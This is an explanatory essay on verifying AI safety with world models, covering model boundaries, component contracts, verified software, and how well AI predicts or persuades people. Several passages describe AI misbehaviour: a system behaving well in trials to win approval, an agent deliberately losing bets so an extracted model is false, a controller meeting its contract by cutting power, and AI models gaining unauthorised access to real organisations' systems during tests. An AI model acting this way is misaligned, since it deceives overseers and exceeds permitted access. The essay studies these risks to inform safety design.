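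Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend their time on direct threat modelling, which means listing what worries them and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem. For a synthesis machine, a team might ask who would misuse it, which sequences they would want and how they could get past the checks. The team can start immediately, without first modelling human biology.

But a list of threats can have gaps too. If nobody on the team thinks of a drifting ship, it will be missing from both their threat list and a formal model of the bridge. Threat modelling also gives no numerical bound on the risks it covers. Its advantage is that it doesn't offer a guarantee that people might mistake for complete protection.

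Shifting the problem from the AI system to a world model can still be worthwhile if the world model is easier to check. A world model can be much simpler than a system that acts well in that world, just as the rules of Go are much simpler than a program that plays it well. Dalrymple and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether interpretable world models are easier to build than interpretable AI systems in any particular domain. The answer may be yes for a computer chip, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for public opinion.

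### Assumptions in every safety method

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

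The first part of this reply is correct, and Hatfield-Dodds's preferred method has no advantage on this point. A developer who tests a chatbot before releasing it assumes that future users will resemble the testers, and a team that models threats assumes that it has listed the important ones.

But some of a world model's assumptions are implicit. A traffic model may have no variable for black ice, for example, and a reader has to notice that it's missing. Almost every model also depends on the assumption that nothing outside it matters, which is hard to check by reading the model.

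The second part of the reply is too strong, because different methods need different assumptions. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and none has a serious reaction. A standard calculation then gives 95 per cent confidence that such reactions affect fewer than about one person in 1,000. It assumes that future patients will resemble those in the trial, but it doesn't need a model of how the drug works. Researchers can therefore get useful evidence about safety even when they can't build an adequate model.

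That evidence is weaker when the thing being tested can adapt. A capable AI system might behave well in trials in order to gain approval, which a drug doesn't do. So the reply is more persuasive for the dangerous systems that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind than for technology in general, though it doesn't show that an adequate model is possible.

They also say the world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. This is a sound answer to uncertainty about quantities in the model, but it doesn't cover something the modellers never thought of, such as the soil bacteria in the fungicide example.

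### Dangerous plans as evidence for accurate models

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the sceptics that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans very reliably, which requires it to predict the world well. They argue that if such a system is possible, then sufficiently accurate world models are possible too.

The reply is right that the claim that an AI system could reliably outmanoeuvre every government on Earth is in tension with the claim that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to model. But the reply assumes that an AI system must succeed reliably to be dangerous. A system could attempt something with a 5 per cent chance of success and cause a catastrophe by luck, or by failing badly.

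An attacker also needs to know less than a verifier does. A burglar needs to find only one unlocked window, whereas a guard has to know about all of them. An attacker can also learn by trial and error, but a verifier has to predict the consequences of a plan before it starts. An AI system can therefore be dangerous even if its world model is much too narrow to support a safety guarantee.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that makes the connection between competence and modelling more precise. The paper had the title *General agents need world models* when it appeared at a machine-learning conference. Its setting is a simple kind of world called a controlled Markov process:

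- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and it never changes.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching a door, pushing it and finding it open, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures the agent's competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

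The theorem says that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its world. If P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when a robot pushes it. The researcher tells the robot to push the door 100 times, but first to turn left to bet that the door will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times. A perfectly competent robot turns right when k is below 70 and left when k is 70 or more. The researcher can infer the probability from this switch without seeing the door or the inside of the robot.

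The table gives the largest error that the formula allows in a few cases.

| True probability | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10,001 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 901 | 0.075 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.0047 |

The error in the model recovered from an agent's choices falls as the agent becomes more competent or can achieve deeper goals. Even an agent that fails 90 per cent of the time reveals an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Richens and colleagues also prove that this doesn't hold for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can perform its task perfectly, yet nobody can recover even rough probabilities from its choices.

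They tested the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and longer records produced more competent agents. As the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the rate in the theorem. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The result is encouraging, but a world with 20 fully visible states is much simpler than a bank or a human body.

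### From an agent's knowledge to a safety model

The theorem supports part of the reply from Dalrymple and colleagues. If an AI system is competent at a wide range of long tasks, its behaviour contains accurate information about how its world works. Richens and colleagues point out that no agent can therefore be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in a world that nobody can learn to model well. They suggest that developers could extract models from capable agents and use them for safety, and that these models would become more accurate as the agents become more dangerous.

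But the recovered model covers only what the agent's goals require. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming the agent is competent at goals that test every part of the world, including odd ones such as opening a door at most 70 times. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) criticises the assumption that an agent's model is valid everywhere. It argues that real agents understand only parts of the world, and that one badly understood transition can ruin a worst-case guarantee even if most successful plans never use it. It therefore looks for ways to certify an agent for specific tasks, which would give something like a narrow guarantee.

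The recovered model can be especially unreliable for rare events. In the table's last row, the true probability is 0.1 per cent, but the error can be almost 0.5 percentage points, so the model could give the event a probability of zero. With the same failure rate, the depth would have to exceed about 2,200 for the possible error to be smaller than the true probability. That rare event may be the one that matters most in a safety model, for example if it is the escape of a virus from a laboratory.

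The setting also leaves out hidden facts and random choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), which ARIA funded, extends the theorem to both. For agents that choose at random, the extension requires a failure rate below one half. This is because an agent that bets by flipping a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" wins half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best choice, but its behaviour reveals nothing about the door. Randomness also makes the estimate less accurate. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the new bound allows an error of about 0.12, compared with 0.075 in the original theorem.

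Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original statement requires. But hidden facts remain a problem. If all states look alike to the agent, its choices may not reveal the probabilities at all. Depositors' private intentions and undetected infections are hidden facts, and they are often what a safety model most needs to include.

The breadth of the recovered model is also limited in a way that more competence wouldn't fix, because the researcher has to describe the goals and so needs words for the states of the world before starting. A researcher with no concept of soil bacteria cannot offer a bet about them, and the recovered model will omit the bacteria even if the agent knows about them. The agent must also try to win the bets. If it lost some deliberately, as a dangerous agent might have a reason to do, the recovered model would be false.

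People might be unable to audit even an accurate recovered model. The experiment's world has 2,000 possible transitions (20 × 5 × 20), which a person could read through. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and more than a billion billion possible transitions for each action, so a useful model would have to be more compact. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) recommends that agents learn reusable knowledge about objects, physical dynamics and the results of actions, and adapt it to each new environment. Knowledge in that form might be short enough for people to read. But the theorem gives only a list of probabilities, not a way to find the general rules behind them.

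Current AI agents make an adequate world model even harder to build. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), agents built on language models often have parts of a world model, but these are scattered across prompts, model weights, databases, tools and the code that controls the agents. This makes the parts hard to inspect or update. An agent can contain enough knowledge to be dangerous without giving its developers a model that a verifier could use.

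## Where the boundary of a model can be drawn

An adequate world model is easier to build if engineers can separate a task from the rest of the world, because they then have to describe only what lies inside the boundary. Supporters of narrow models think engineers can often do this, whereas supporters of a near-complete model expect a capable AI system's effects to extend beyond any such boundary. Each side may be right about different tasks, depending on which variables the specification includes and what can change them.

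### Working back from the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to be fine-grained enough to express the specification, and to represent the conditions in which each of its parts applies. They don't give a step-by-step method for deciding what to include. One method is to start from the specification and trace causes backwards:

1. List the variables in the specification, and every channel through which the AI system can affect anything outside itself.
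2. For each variable, add whatever can change it directly.
3. Repeat this for the new variables until every path leads back to one of the system's channels or to something the system can't influence.
4. Stop a path earlier only if an explicit assumption or a worst-case bound replaces everything beyond that point.

The model needs only a range of values for causes that the system can't influence, such as the wind in the electricity grid example, but it needs to describe how any causes the system can influence respond to the system's outputs.

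Engineers who verify computer chips use a similar method, called cone-of-influence reduction, to discard the parts of a circuit that can't affect the property they want to prove. A program can find those parts by tracing the connections in the circuit's complete wiring diagram. Nobody has such a diagram of the world, so the boundary of a world model can only be as reliable as the engineer's knowledge of what affects what.

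The choice in the fourth step also matters. Suppose a controller has to keep the vaccines in a refrigerator below 8°C. Heat leaks in faster when the room is warmer, so the room's temperature belongs in the model. The engineer could assume that the room never gets hotter than 30°C, but that might be false. A bound of 60°C would be much safer, since no weather station has recorded a temperature that high. But the leak is proportional to the temperature difference between the room and the interior, which would rise from 22 degrees to 52, so the refrigerator would need more than twice the cooling power. With a loose enough bound, no affordable refrigerator would pass.

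### Three specifications for a DNA screener

The program that screens orders for synthetic DNA only ever approves or rejects an order, but the boundary of the model it needs can change greatly with the specification.

| Specification | What the model contains | What ends the remaining paths |
|---|---|---|
| Never approve an order that contains a listed sequence | The text of the order, the list and the decision | No paths remain, because the program contains every variable |
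| Never approve a sequence with a harmful function | The same, plus which molecule a sequence produces and what that molecule does in a living body | A worst-case bound: any customer might put the molecule to its worst use |
| Never contribute to an epidemic | The same, plus customers, laboratories, other suppliers, contact between people, and the response of doctors and governments | No convincing assumption or bound |

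The first specification concerns only text. The engineer proves that the program never approves an order containing a sequence on the list. The rule can also cover near matches if it defines them by comparing letters. If the specification says that the machine must never *make* a listed sequence, the engineer must also rule out the machine making something that the program rejected. A proof about the machine's controller can do this.

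This boundary is very clear, but it relies on whoever compiles the list to know which sequences are dangerous. If they miss one, the program can approve it without violating the specification. The list is a proxy for harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that works well in normal situations can fail once someone optimises against it. A list is therefore better protection against a customer who orders a known sequence than against an AI system that searches for harmful sequences the program will approve.

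The second specification adds molecular biology to the model, which can still leave out the customer. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version, the screener rejects sequences that "could be used" to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. The word "could" sets a worst-case bound on human conduct. The screener has to reject a sequence if anybody could misuse it, so the customer's intentions and skill are irrelevant.

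The same caution is harder to apply to the biology. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders, of which five are harmful, and the model cannot predict the function of one order in ten. To be sure of catching all five, the screener has to reject every order the model cannot predict, or about 1,000. That meets the safety requirement, but most of those orders would be harmless, and Dalrymple and colleagues also want the screener to accept useful sequences. Better biological knowledge would reduce false alarms without changing the model's boundary. Steve Omohundro's proposal to require a digital signature from an approved body avoids the problem because the machine only has to check the signature, which is something like the first specification.

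Under the third specification, the variable is the number of people infected, anywhere and at any later time. Whether the sequence leads to those infections depends on who receives the order, what they intend, how careful their laboratory is, how people travel and what governments do. The word "contribute" also requires a comparison with what would have happened if the screener had decided otherwise. A customer whom one company turns away might buy from another, so the model must also include the other suppliers.

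A worst-case bound doesn't help here, because rejecting an order can also contribute to an epidemic. If the customer is developing a vaccine, a refusal may delay it, and more people will catch the disease. Under the other two specifications, a screener that rejected every order would be safe, though useless. Under this one, if the model allows the worst consequences of each decision, the verifier can approve neither accepting the order nor rejecting it. Choosing between them requires estimates of how likely different people are to take various actions.

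### Components that rely on one another

An assumption at a boundary still needs justification. Engineers who verify hardware and software have long handled such assumptions through assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof about each component relies on explicit assumptions about its surroundings. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) gives a standard form for these assumptions. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A describes how the surroundings must behave and G describes what the component must do whenever they behave that way. The engineer shows that the component meets its contract by proving that A implies G.

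Each team can then prove that its component meets its contract without modelling the inside of every other component. When the teams join their components, they check that each assumption follows from the other components' guarantees or from a fact about the outside world. They can replace a component without redoing the other proofs if the new one needs no stronger assumptions and its guarantees are at least as strong. Engineers call this refinement. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) extends the contract method to systems with random behaviour.

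Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same kind of reasoning for AI systems. They point out that some AI components have no formal specification of their own, so engineers can't simply write a contract for each part. They cite methods that automatically infer how to divide a system into components and which contracts to place between them.

Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together if their models leave out a variable they share. Suppose a hospital puts two vaccine refrigerators in a small storeroom that reaches at most 22°C without them. Each comes with a proof that its vaccines stay below 8°C as long as the room is no hotter than 30°C. Each also warms the room by 5°C. The room would stay within the limit with one refrigerator, at 27°C or less, but with two it can reach 32°C, where neither proof applies and the vaccines may spoil.

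Neither model has a variable for the heat the refrigerators release. Each contract takes the room temperature as given and guarantees only the temperature inside one refrigerator, so someone comparing the two contracts would find no conflict.

If the engineers add the missing variable, they can find the problem with the same comparison. Each refrigerator now guarantees that it warms the room by at most 5 degrees, and assumes that the room would be no hotter than 25°C without it. One refrigerator alone can heat the room to 22 + 5 = 27°C, which is hotter than the other assumes, so the check fails before anybody installs them. With more efficient models that each add at most 4 degrees, the assumption becomes 26°C. One refrigerator alone can then heat the room to exactly 26°C, so the check passes.

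Even then, the reasoning may be circular. A refrigerator works harder in a hot room, so each one may warm the room by at most 4 degrees only while the room stays at or below 30°C, which depends on the other refrigerator keeping to the same limit. The engineers can avoid this circularity by reasoning forward in time. Suppose the heat released in one minute determines the room's temperature in the next. If the room is at or below 30°C now, both refrigerators keep to their limits, so the room will be at or below 22 + 4 + 4 = 30°C a minute later. A room that starts at or below 30°C therefore stays at or below 30°C.

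*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) introduces an operation called fusion for contracts that share local variables, because simpler ways of combining such contracts can be inappropriate. Engineers still have to know that the components share a variable before they can name it in the contracts. The soybean farmers' separate models would also have passed such a check, because they all left out the effect of the harvests on the price.

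Contracts have another weakness that matters more for AI systems than for refrigerators. *Pacti* (2023), a paper on software for analysing contracts, defines contracts so that a component must meet its guarantee only in surroundings that satisfy the assumption. A system can therefore satisfy its contract by making the assumption false. Suppose a controller must keep vaccines cold as long as the power is on. If it can switch off the building's power, it can let the vaccines spoil without breaking the contract.

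An AI system that searches for easy ways to satisfy its specification might find this loophole, so engineers must also prove that the system's outputs can't make A false. The grid controller had a milder version of this problem, since its choices could affect prices and push demand outside the assumed range.

### Software flaws that nobody has found

Tracing causes backwards seems to fail once a path leads through an ordinary computer. An undiscovered flaw might let a program change almost anything on the machine, and the engineer can't add an unknown flaw to the model. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* raised this worry, asking how a model could guarantee even that a screen correctly shows which program is running.

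If the verifier rejected every action that might exploit a flaw in the computer, it would not have to prove that the computer has none. The commenter agreed that this seemed easier, but guessed that no competitive method for doing it would be available soon.

Verifying components is a more complete answer. A software flaw is an input that makes a component do something its specification does not permit. A proof that the component meets its specification on every input therefore rules out all such flaws, including undiscovered ones. The world model then needs to contain only the behavior that the specification permits, which may be much simpler than the program.

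In the screen example, the path from an untrusted program to the display runs through the kernel and then the graphics driver. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to memory and devices. If engineers prove that no ordinary program can alter the list of running programs or the part of memory that holds the picture, the path ends at the kernel, and the model can leave out everything else about the untrusted program, including how intelligent it is.

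In *flexHEG*, a talk on secure hardware, Dalrymple (2025) cites a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that people can build software without exploitable bugs. He thinks the mathematics is settled and most of the remaining work is development. One of his examples is adding and verifying drivers for Nvidia's chips in seL4, a formally verified kernel. This would take a lot of labour, which AI might partly automate. He argues that in software, a defender beats an attacker when both have the best possible tools.

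He accepts that attackers could still tamper with hardware before delivery or interfere with it electromagnetically. The boundary has therefore moved to the hardware, and the proof must assume that the chips behave as their designers intended. Rowhammer showed that this assumption can fail too. But chips, unlike undiscovered flaws, can be inspected, and a team can control who handles them.

The answer is sound in principle, but it doesn't settle how much effort verification would take, which the commenter had also raised. A later reviewer in the same discussion understood that davidad would verify everything on the computer but thought the objection still held. The same kind of verification also can't be applied to people. The commenter described computers as "easy mode" compared with guaranteeing that a sentence won't persuade somebody in a way they wouldn't have approved of beforehand.

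### Tests with an open connection

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It reported a fourth case that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test meant to be cut off from the internet. Google and Meta also reported breaches. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), the testing company Irregular confirmed that all four companies' cases were part of the same issue.

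The boundary in these tests rested on the false assumption that no path led to the internet, so the list of channels in the first step of the procedure was incomplete. Even a perfect proof that the models could do no harm in the simulated network would not have ruled out harm to the real organisations. The failures were also not independent, because four companies relied on the same supplier's setup.

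This is good evidence that a boundary can fail for mundane reasons, even in organisations with plenty of expertise. It is weaker evidence against boundaries in general, because somebody could have tested the connection beforehand or used machines with no route to the internet. An assumption like this needs someone responsible for checking it, and preferably a monitor that detects when it fails.

A participant in the discussion of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* described the plan as several boxes. A Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, surrounds the hardware. The interface allows the AI system only to propose policies within the world model, and the verifier then checks them. The world model can predict the effects of a policy that passes through the interface, but not those of a signal that leaks through the cage. The cage and the interface must therefore ensure that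 the system can act only through the listed channels, and people have to verify them separately.

### Tasks with a defensible boundary

A model's boundary is defensible if every path across it is covered by either an assumption or a bound. People must be able to check the assumption, and the AI system must be unable to make it false. The bound must be loose enough to be true but tight enough to let the system do some useful work. It also helps a great deal if the system has a default output, such as rejecting an order, that is safe without further modelling.

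Matching orders against a list, translating code, checking a login and limiting the number of operations on a chip all meet this test. The grid controller meets it if its outputs go only to power stations and demand stays within the given range whatever dispatch the controller chooses. Screening DNA for harmful function also has a defensible boundary, but knowledge of the biology inside it is still incomplete. Engineers can use a clear boundary to identify the science they need, though that science may not have been done yet.

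The reviewer of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* asked which other tasks the plan could handle, and mentioned robot factories, household robots, software for people to run and designs for physical objects. None of these has a single answer, because the boundary depends on what the specification requires:

| Task | A specification with a defensible boundary | A specification without one |
|---|---|---|
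| Writing software | The program calculates a tax bill correctly and cannot open a network connection | Nobody suffers because of how people use the program |
| Designing an object | A steel bracket holds a stated load | A new material never harms anyone who makes, uses or discards it |
| Running a robot factory | No machine moves while a person is inside the fence | The finished robots never cause harm |
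| Household help | The robot's arm never exceeds a stated speed and force | No harm comes to anybody in the home |

The specifications in the middle column limit the product or machine itself, and engineers can measure whether it stays within those limits. Those in the right column cover its effects on people. A robot arm that always moves gently can still hand somebody the wrong medicine, and a model of speed and force has no variable for that. The middle-column specifications are worth having because gentle arms and locked fences prevent many injuries, but it would be wrong to describe a robot that meets them as unable to cause harm.

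Some tasks have no useful specification of the first kind. Dalrymple and colleagues note that safety can often be defined to suit the context of a task-specific service, whereas general-purpose assistants may need broad definitions of harm. An assistant that gives medical, financial or political advice does almost all its good and harm through what people do after reading its answers. An engineer can prove that the answers contain no forbidden words or stay under a set length, but hardly anyone would call that safety. Planning strategy for a government and managing a large investment fund raise the same problem, and refusing to act isn't reliably safe in either case.

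For such tasks, supporters of a near-complete model are right that the causal paths continue. Nearly all of them pass through human decisions, so a verifier can trace them only if the world model includes people in some form.

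## How to model people

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to include human behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They add that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do most of the mental work people can do. For example, to predict exactly what a mathematician will write next, a model has to do the mathematics. A verifier that relied on such a model would use one powerful AI system to justify trust in another.

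One proposal for keeping the model interpretable is to treat people's behaviour as nondeterministic, a form of conservative overapproximation. The model lists what each person might do, without saying how likely each action is, and the proof has to hold for every action on the list. The modeller doesn't have to predict what anyone will decide, but does have to make sure the list includes every possible action.

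### A pedestrian near a moving car

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres an hour. It takes 0.5 seconds to react to a hazard, covering 5 metres, and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 10/5 = 2 seconds and another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, so the car stops after 2.5 seconds and 15 metres.

The only rule in the model of pedestrians is that nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second, an easy jog. A pedestrian can therefore cover at most 7.5 metres in 2.5 seconds. If nobody is within 7.5 metres of any point on the next 15 metres of the car's path, the car can stop before anybody reaches it (ignoring the width of the car and the pedestrian). The car starts to brake as soon as somebody comes that close. The proof holds even for someone who is looking at a phone, chasing a ball or trying to cause an accident, as long as they move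 no faster than 3 metres per second.

Many people can run faster than that, however. A limit of 10 metres per second, about an Olympic sprinter's average speed over 100 metres, would cover nearly everyone, but the clearance would then grow to 25 metres and the car could hardly move in a city.

Even with the lower limit, a pedestrian on the pavement only 2 metres from the car's path could reach it in two-thirds of a second. To stop in that time, the car could travel at no more than 5 × (2/3 − 0.5) metres per second, or about 0.8, which is slower than walking. With the higher limit, the pedestrian could reach the car's path in 0.2 seconds, before the car had reacted, so the car couldn't pass at all.

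Human drivers routinely pass people on pavements because they expect those people to stay there. A designer who wants a self-driving car to do the same has to add an assumption, such as that nobody leaves the pavement without first turning towards the road. Each such assumption makes the car more useful, but it might be wrong.

### Advice, persuasion and markets

Nondeterminism works for the car because a body can move only so far in 2.5 seconds, and because stopping is safe. Neither condition holds for advice. Suppose somebody with a headache asks a chatbot what to do, and it recommends one paracetamol tablet. Let R(m) be the set of things a reader might do after message m. The verifier has to show that every action in R(m) is harmless. If R(m) includes everything a person is physically able to do, it includes taking twenty tablets, whether the chatbot recommends one tablet, says "see a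 doctor" or says nothing. The verifier must then reject every possible output.

The designer could try to count only the harm the message causes. The verifier would then have to compare what the reader does with what they would have done without the message. But the model allows any behavior in both cases, including a reader who would have taken no tablets without the message and takes twenty after reading it.

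To approve the answer, the designer has to remove the overdose from R(m), which means predicting that people who read "one tablet" won't take twenty. The definition from Dalrymple and colleagues allows a compromise, because each behaviour in the set may itself be random. The model could put the chance of an overdose anywhere between zero and one in 100,000, and the verifier could then prove a bound for the whole range. But the designer would need evidence about real readers to justify the upper limit of one in 100,000.

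Persuasion raises the same problem more directly, because the specification is about how people respond. If a system must not persuade anyone to change their vote, and the model treats it as possible for any reader to do so after any message, then every message fails the specification.

In markets, a nondeterministic model of people can be enough to prove that the system's owner is protected, but not that everybody else is. A fund that buys shares without borrowing can't lose more than it paid, whatever other traders do, so proving this doesn't require predicting their behavior. If the specification also protects other investors, the designer has to predict how people will react, because if the model allows a panic after any sale, the system could never sell, as in the bank-run example.

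### Predicting choices in experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict human choices in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The topics included gambling, memory, learning and planning.

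The team trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Centaur gave the choices people actually made an average probability of about 64 per cent (a geometric mean, converted from the paper's log-likelihoods), compared with 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 56 per cent for the original Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

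Centaur also did well on some tasks that differed from its training data. In a game with three options, it gave the actual choices a probability of about 66 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for a specialised model. Its training data had included games with two options and with more than three, but none with three. On logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur's figure was 19 per cent, still better than Llama's 15 per cent.

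In most of these tests, Centaur predicted a participant's next choice from everything they had done so far. A safety model must predict a whole course of behaviour before any of it happens, which is harder. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on both tasks. In one game, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 rounds the odds swap, and people typically switch a few rounds later. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right most of the time, but it will never switch when it plays the game itself.

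Centaur had a milder form of this fault. It predicted single choices better than Llama did, but it switched less convincingly when it played by itself, and in some runs it kept choosing the losing option to the end. The choices it predicted in this game came from simulated players, although the other two tests used human data.

The two teams disagree about another game, which tests whether players explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play it unaided and reported that it scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining rounds didn't affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. They also tried a card-sorting test that wasn't in Centaur's training data. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and its mistakes were more like people's when it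 sorted the cards itself.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University, retested Centaur on four tasks where it had done especially well, with the instructions either removed or replaced by an order always to answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When the researchers deleted everything except the choices, it beat those models on two. Its accuracy fell, so it was using some of the context, but much of its success seems to come from patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. That is a serious weakness in a safety model, which has to predict how people's behaviour will change when an AI system changes their situation.

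Centaur also illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. One of the specialised models consists largely of the rule

V ← V + α(r − V),

where V is the value a player places on an option, r is the latest reward and α is how fast the player learns. Anyone can see what this assumes. Centaur has about 70 billion parameters, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises it for predicting behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. On familiar tasks, people who wanted Centaur's accuracy would have to give up an explanation they could audit. In the card-sorting test, though, the simpler specialised model was also the more accurate one, so the trade-off may not hold where the training data run out.

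### Simulated survey respondents

Language models can also answer surveys in place of real people, using profiles of them. *Appendix B* of Pew Research Center's report "Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really" (2026) compares the answers of such "digital twins" with those of American adults surveyed in January 2026. It lists the questions on which the twins' answers were within 5 percentage points of the real ones, on average. The lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only partly overlap, so one model's success on a question doesn't show that the question is easy to simulate.

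In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen (2026) tested four models on an American survey and an international one, and found that the models greatly overstated how well people's demographic identity predicts their opinions. In one task, they exaggerated the differences between groups by a factor of two to four. A safety model with this fault would underestimate how much people within a group differ, and could miss the unusual person whom a message might harm.

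More personal information helps somewhat. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), detailed profiles make it easier to tell one participant from another. But the digital twins' answers still correlated with those of their human counterparts only about as strongly as height correlates with intelligence.

High scores can also be misleading. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a 2026 study in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to social media posts. The models were right 70.7 per cent of the time, but always guessing the most common reactions would have been right 79.3 per cent of the time. In a simpler test of whether people would like or dislike each post, the best models averaged about 65 per cent accuracy, with likes and dislikes weighted equally, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

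### Forecasting average effects

Average reactions are easier to predict because many individual differences cancel out. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. It was good at ranking the treatments by effectiveness, but it estimated their effects to be about twice as large as they were. taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch* reports that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, and that GPT-4 was much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments.

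Training on past experiments can improve such forecasts. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved their predictions for studies the models had never seen.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides stronger evidence with newer models. Vivalt gave the models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast the results. She tested each model only on papers released after its knowledge cutoff. Her main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers. For the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies from person to person),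 compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers.

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that were meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. The ranges from five of the six models did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time, and those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, did so 65 per cent of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict.

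This result is impressive, but Vivalt notes that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. She started with 14,103 questions and couldn't match most of them to a specific number in the finished papers. Also, economists designed the treatments, whereas a guardrail must judge actions chosen by an AI system, which may have chosen them because the guardrail's model is wrong about them.

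An average effect can also hide rare harm. Suppose a message makes one reader in 1,000 worse off by five standard deviations and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 standard deviations, about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's median error. A forecaster could predict the average almost perfectly and still miss the people the message harms.

### When an AI system changes human behaviour

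All these predictions rest on data about people's past behaviour, but an AI system may influence people in ways that nobody has before. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

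The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. Among them were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a follow-up, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at key moments. The AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

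In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control conversation, and the AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

These results show that bounds based on past behaviour can fail, because the highest value observed may not be the highest possible. If a designer had estimated how far one conversation could move opinions from every human persuader in the first two experiments, the highest individual estimate would have been 9.9 points, but the AI average was about 14. A pedestrian's top speed is a safer basis for a bound because human anatomy limits it, whereas persuasion has no known limit of that kind.

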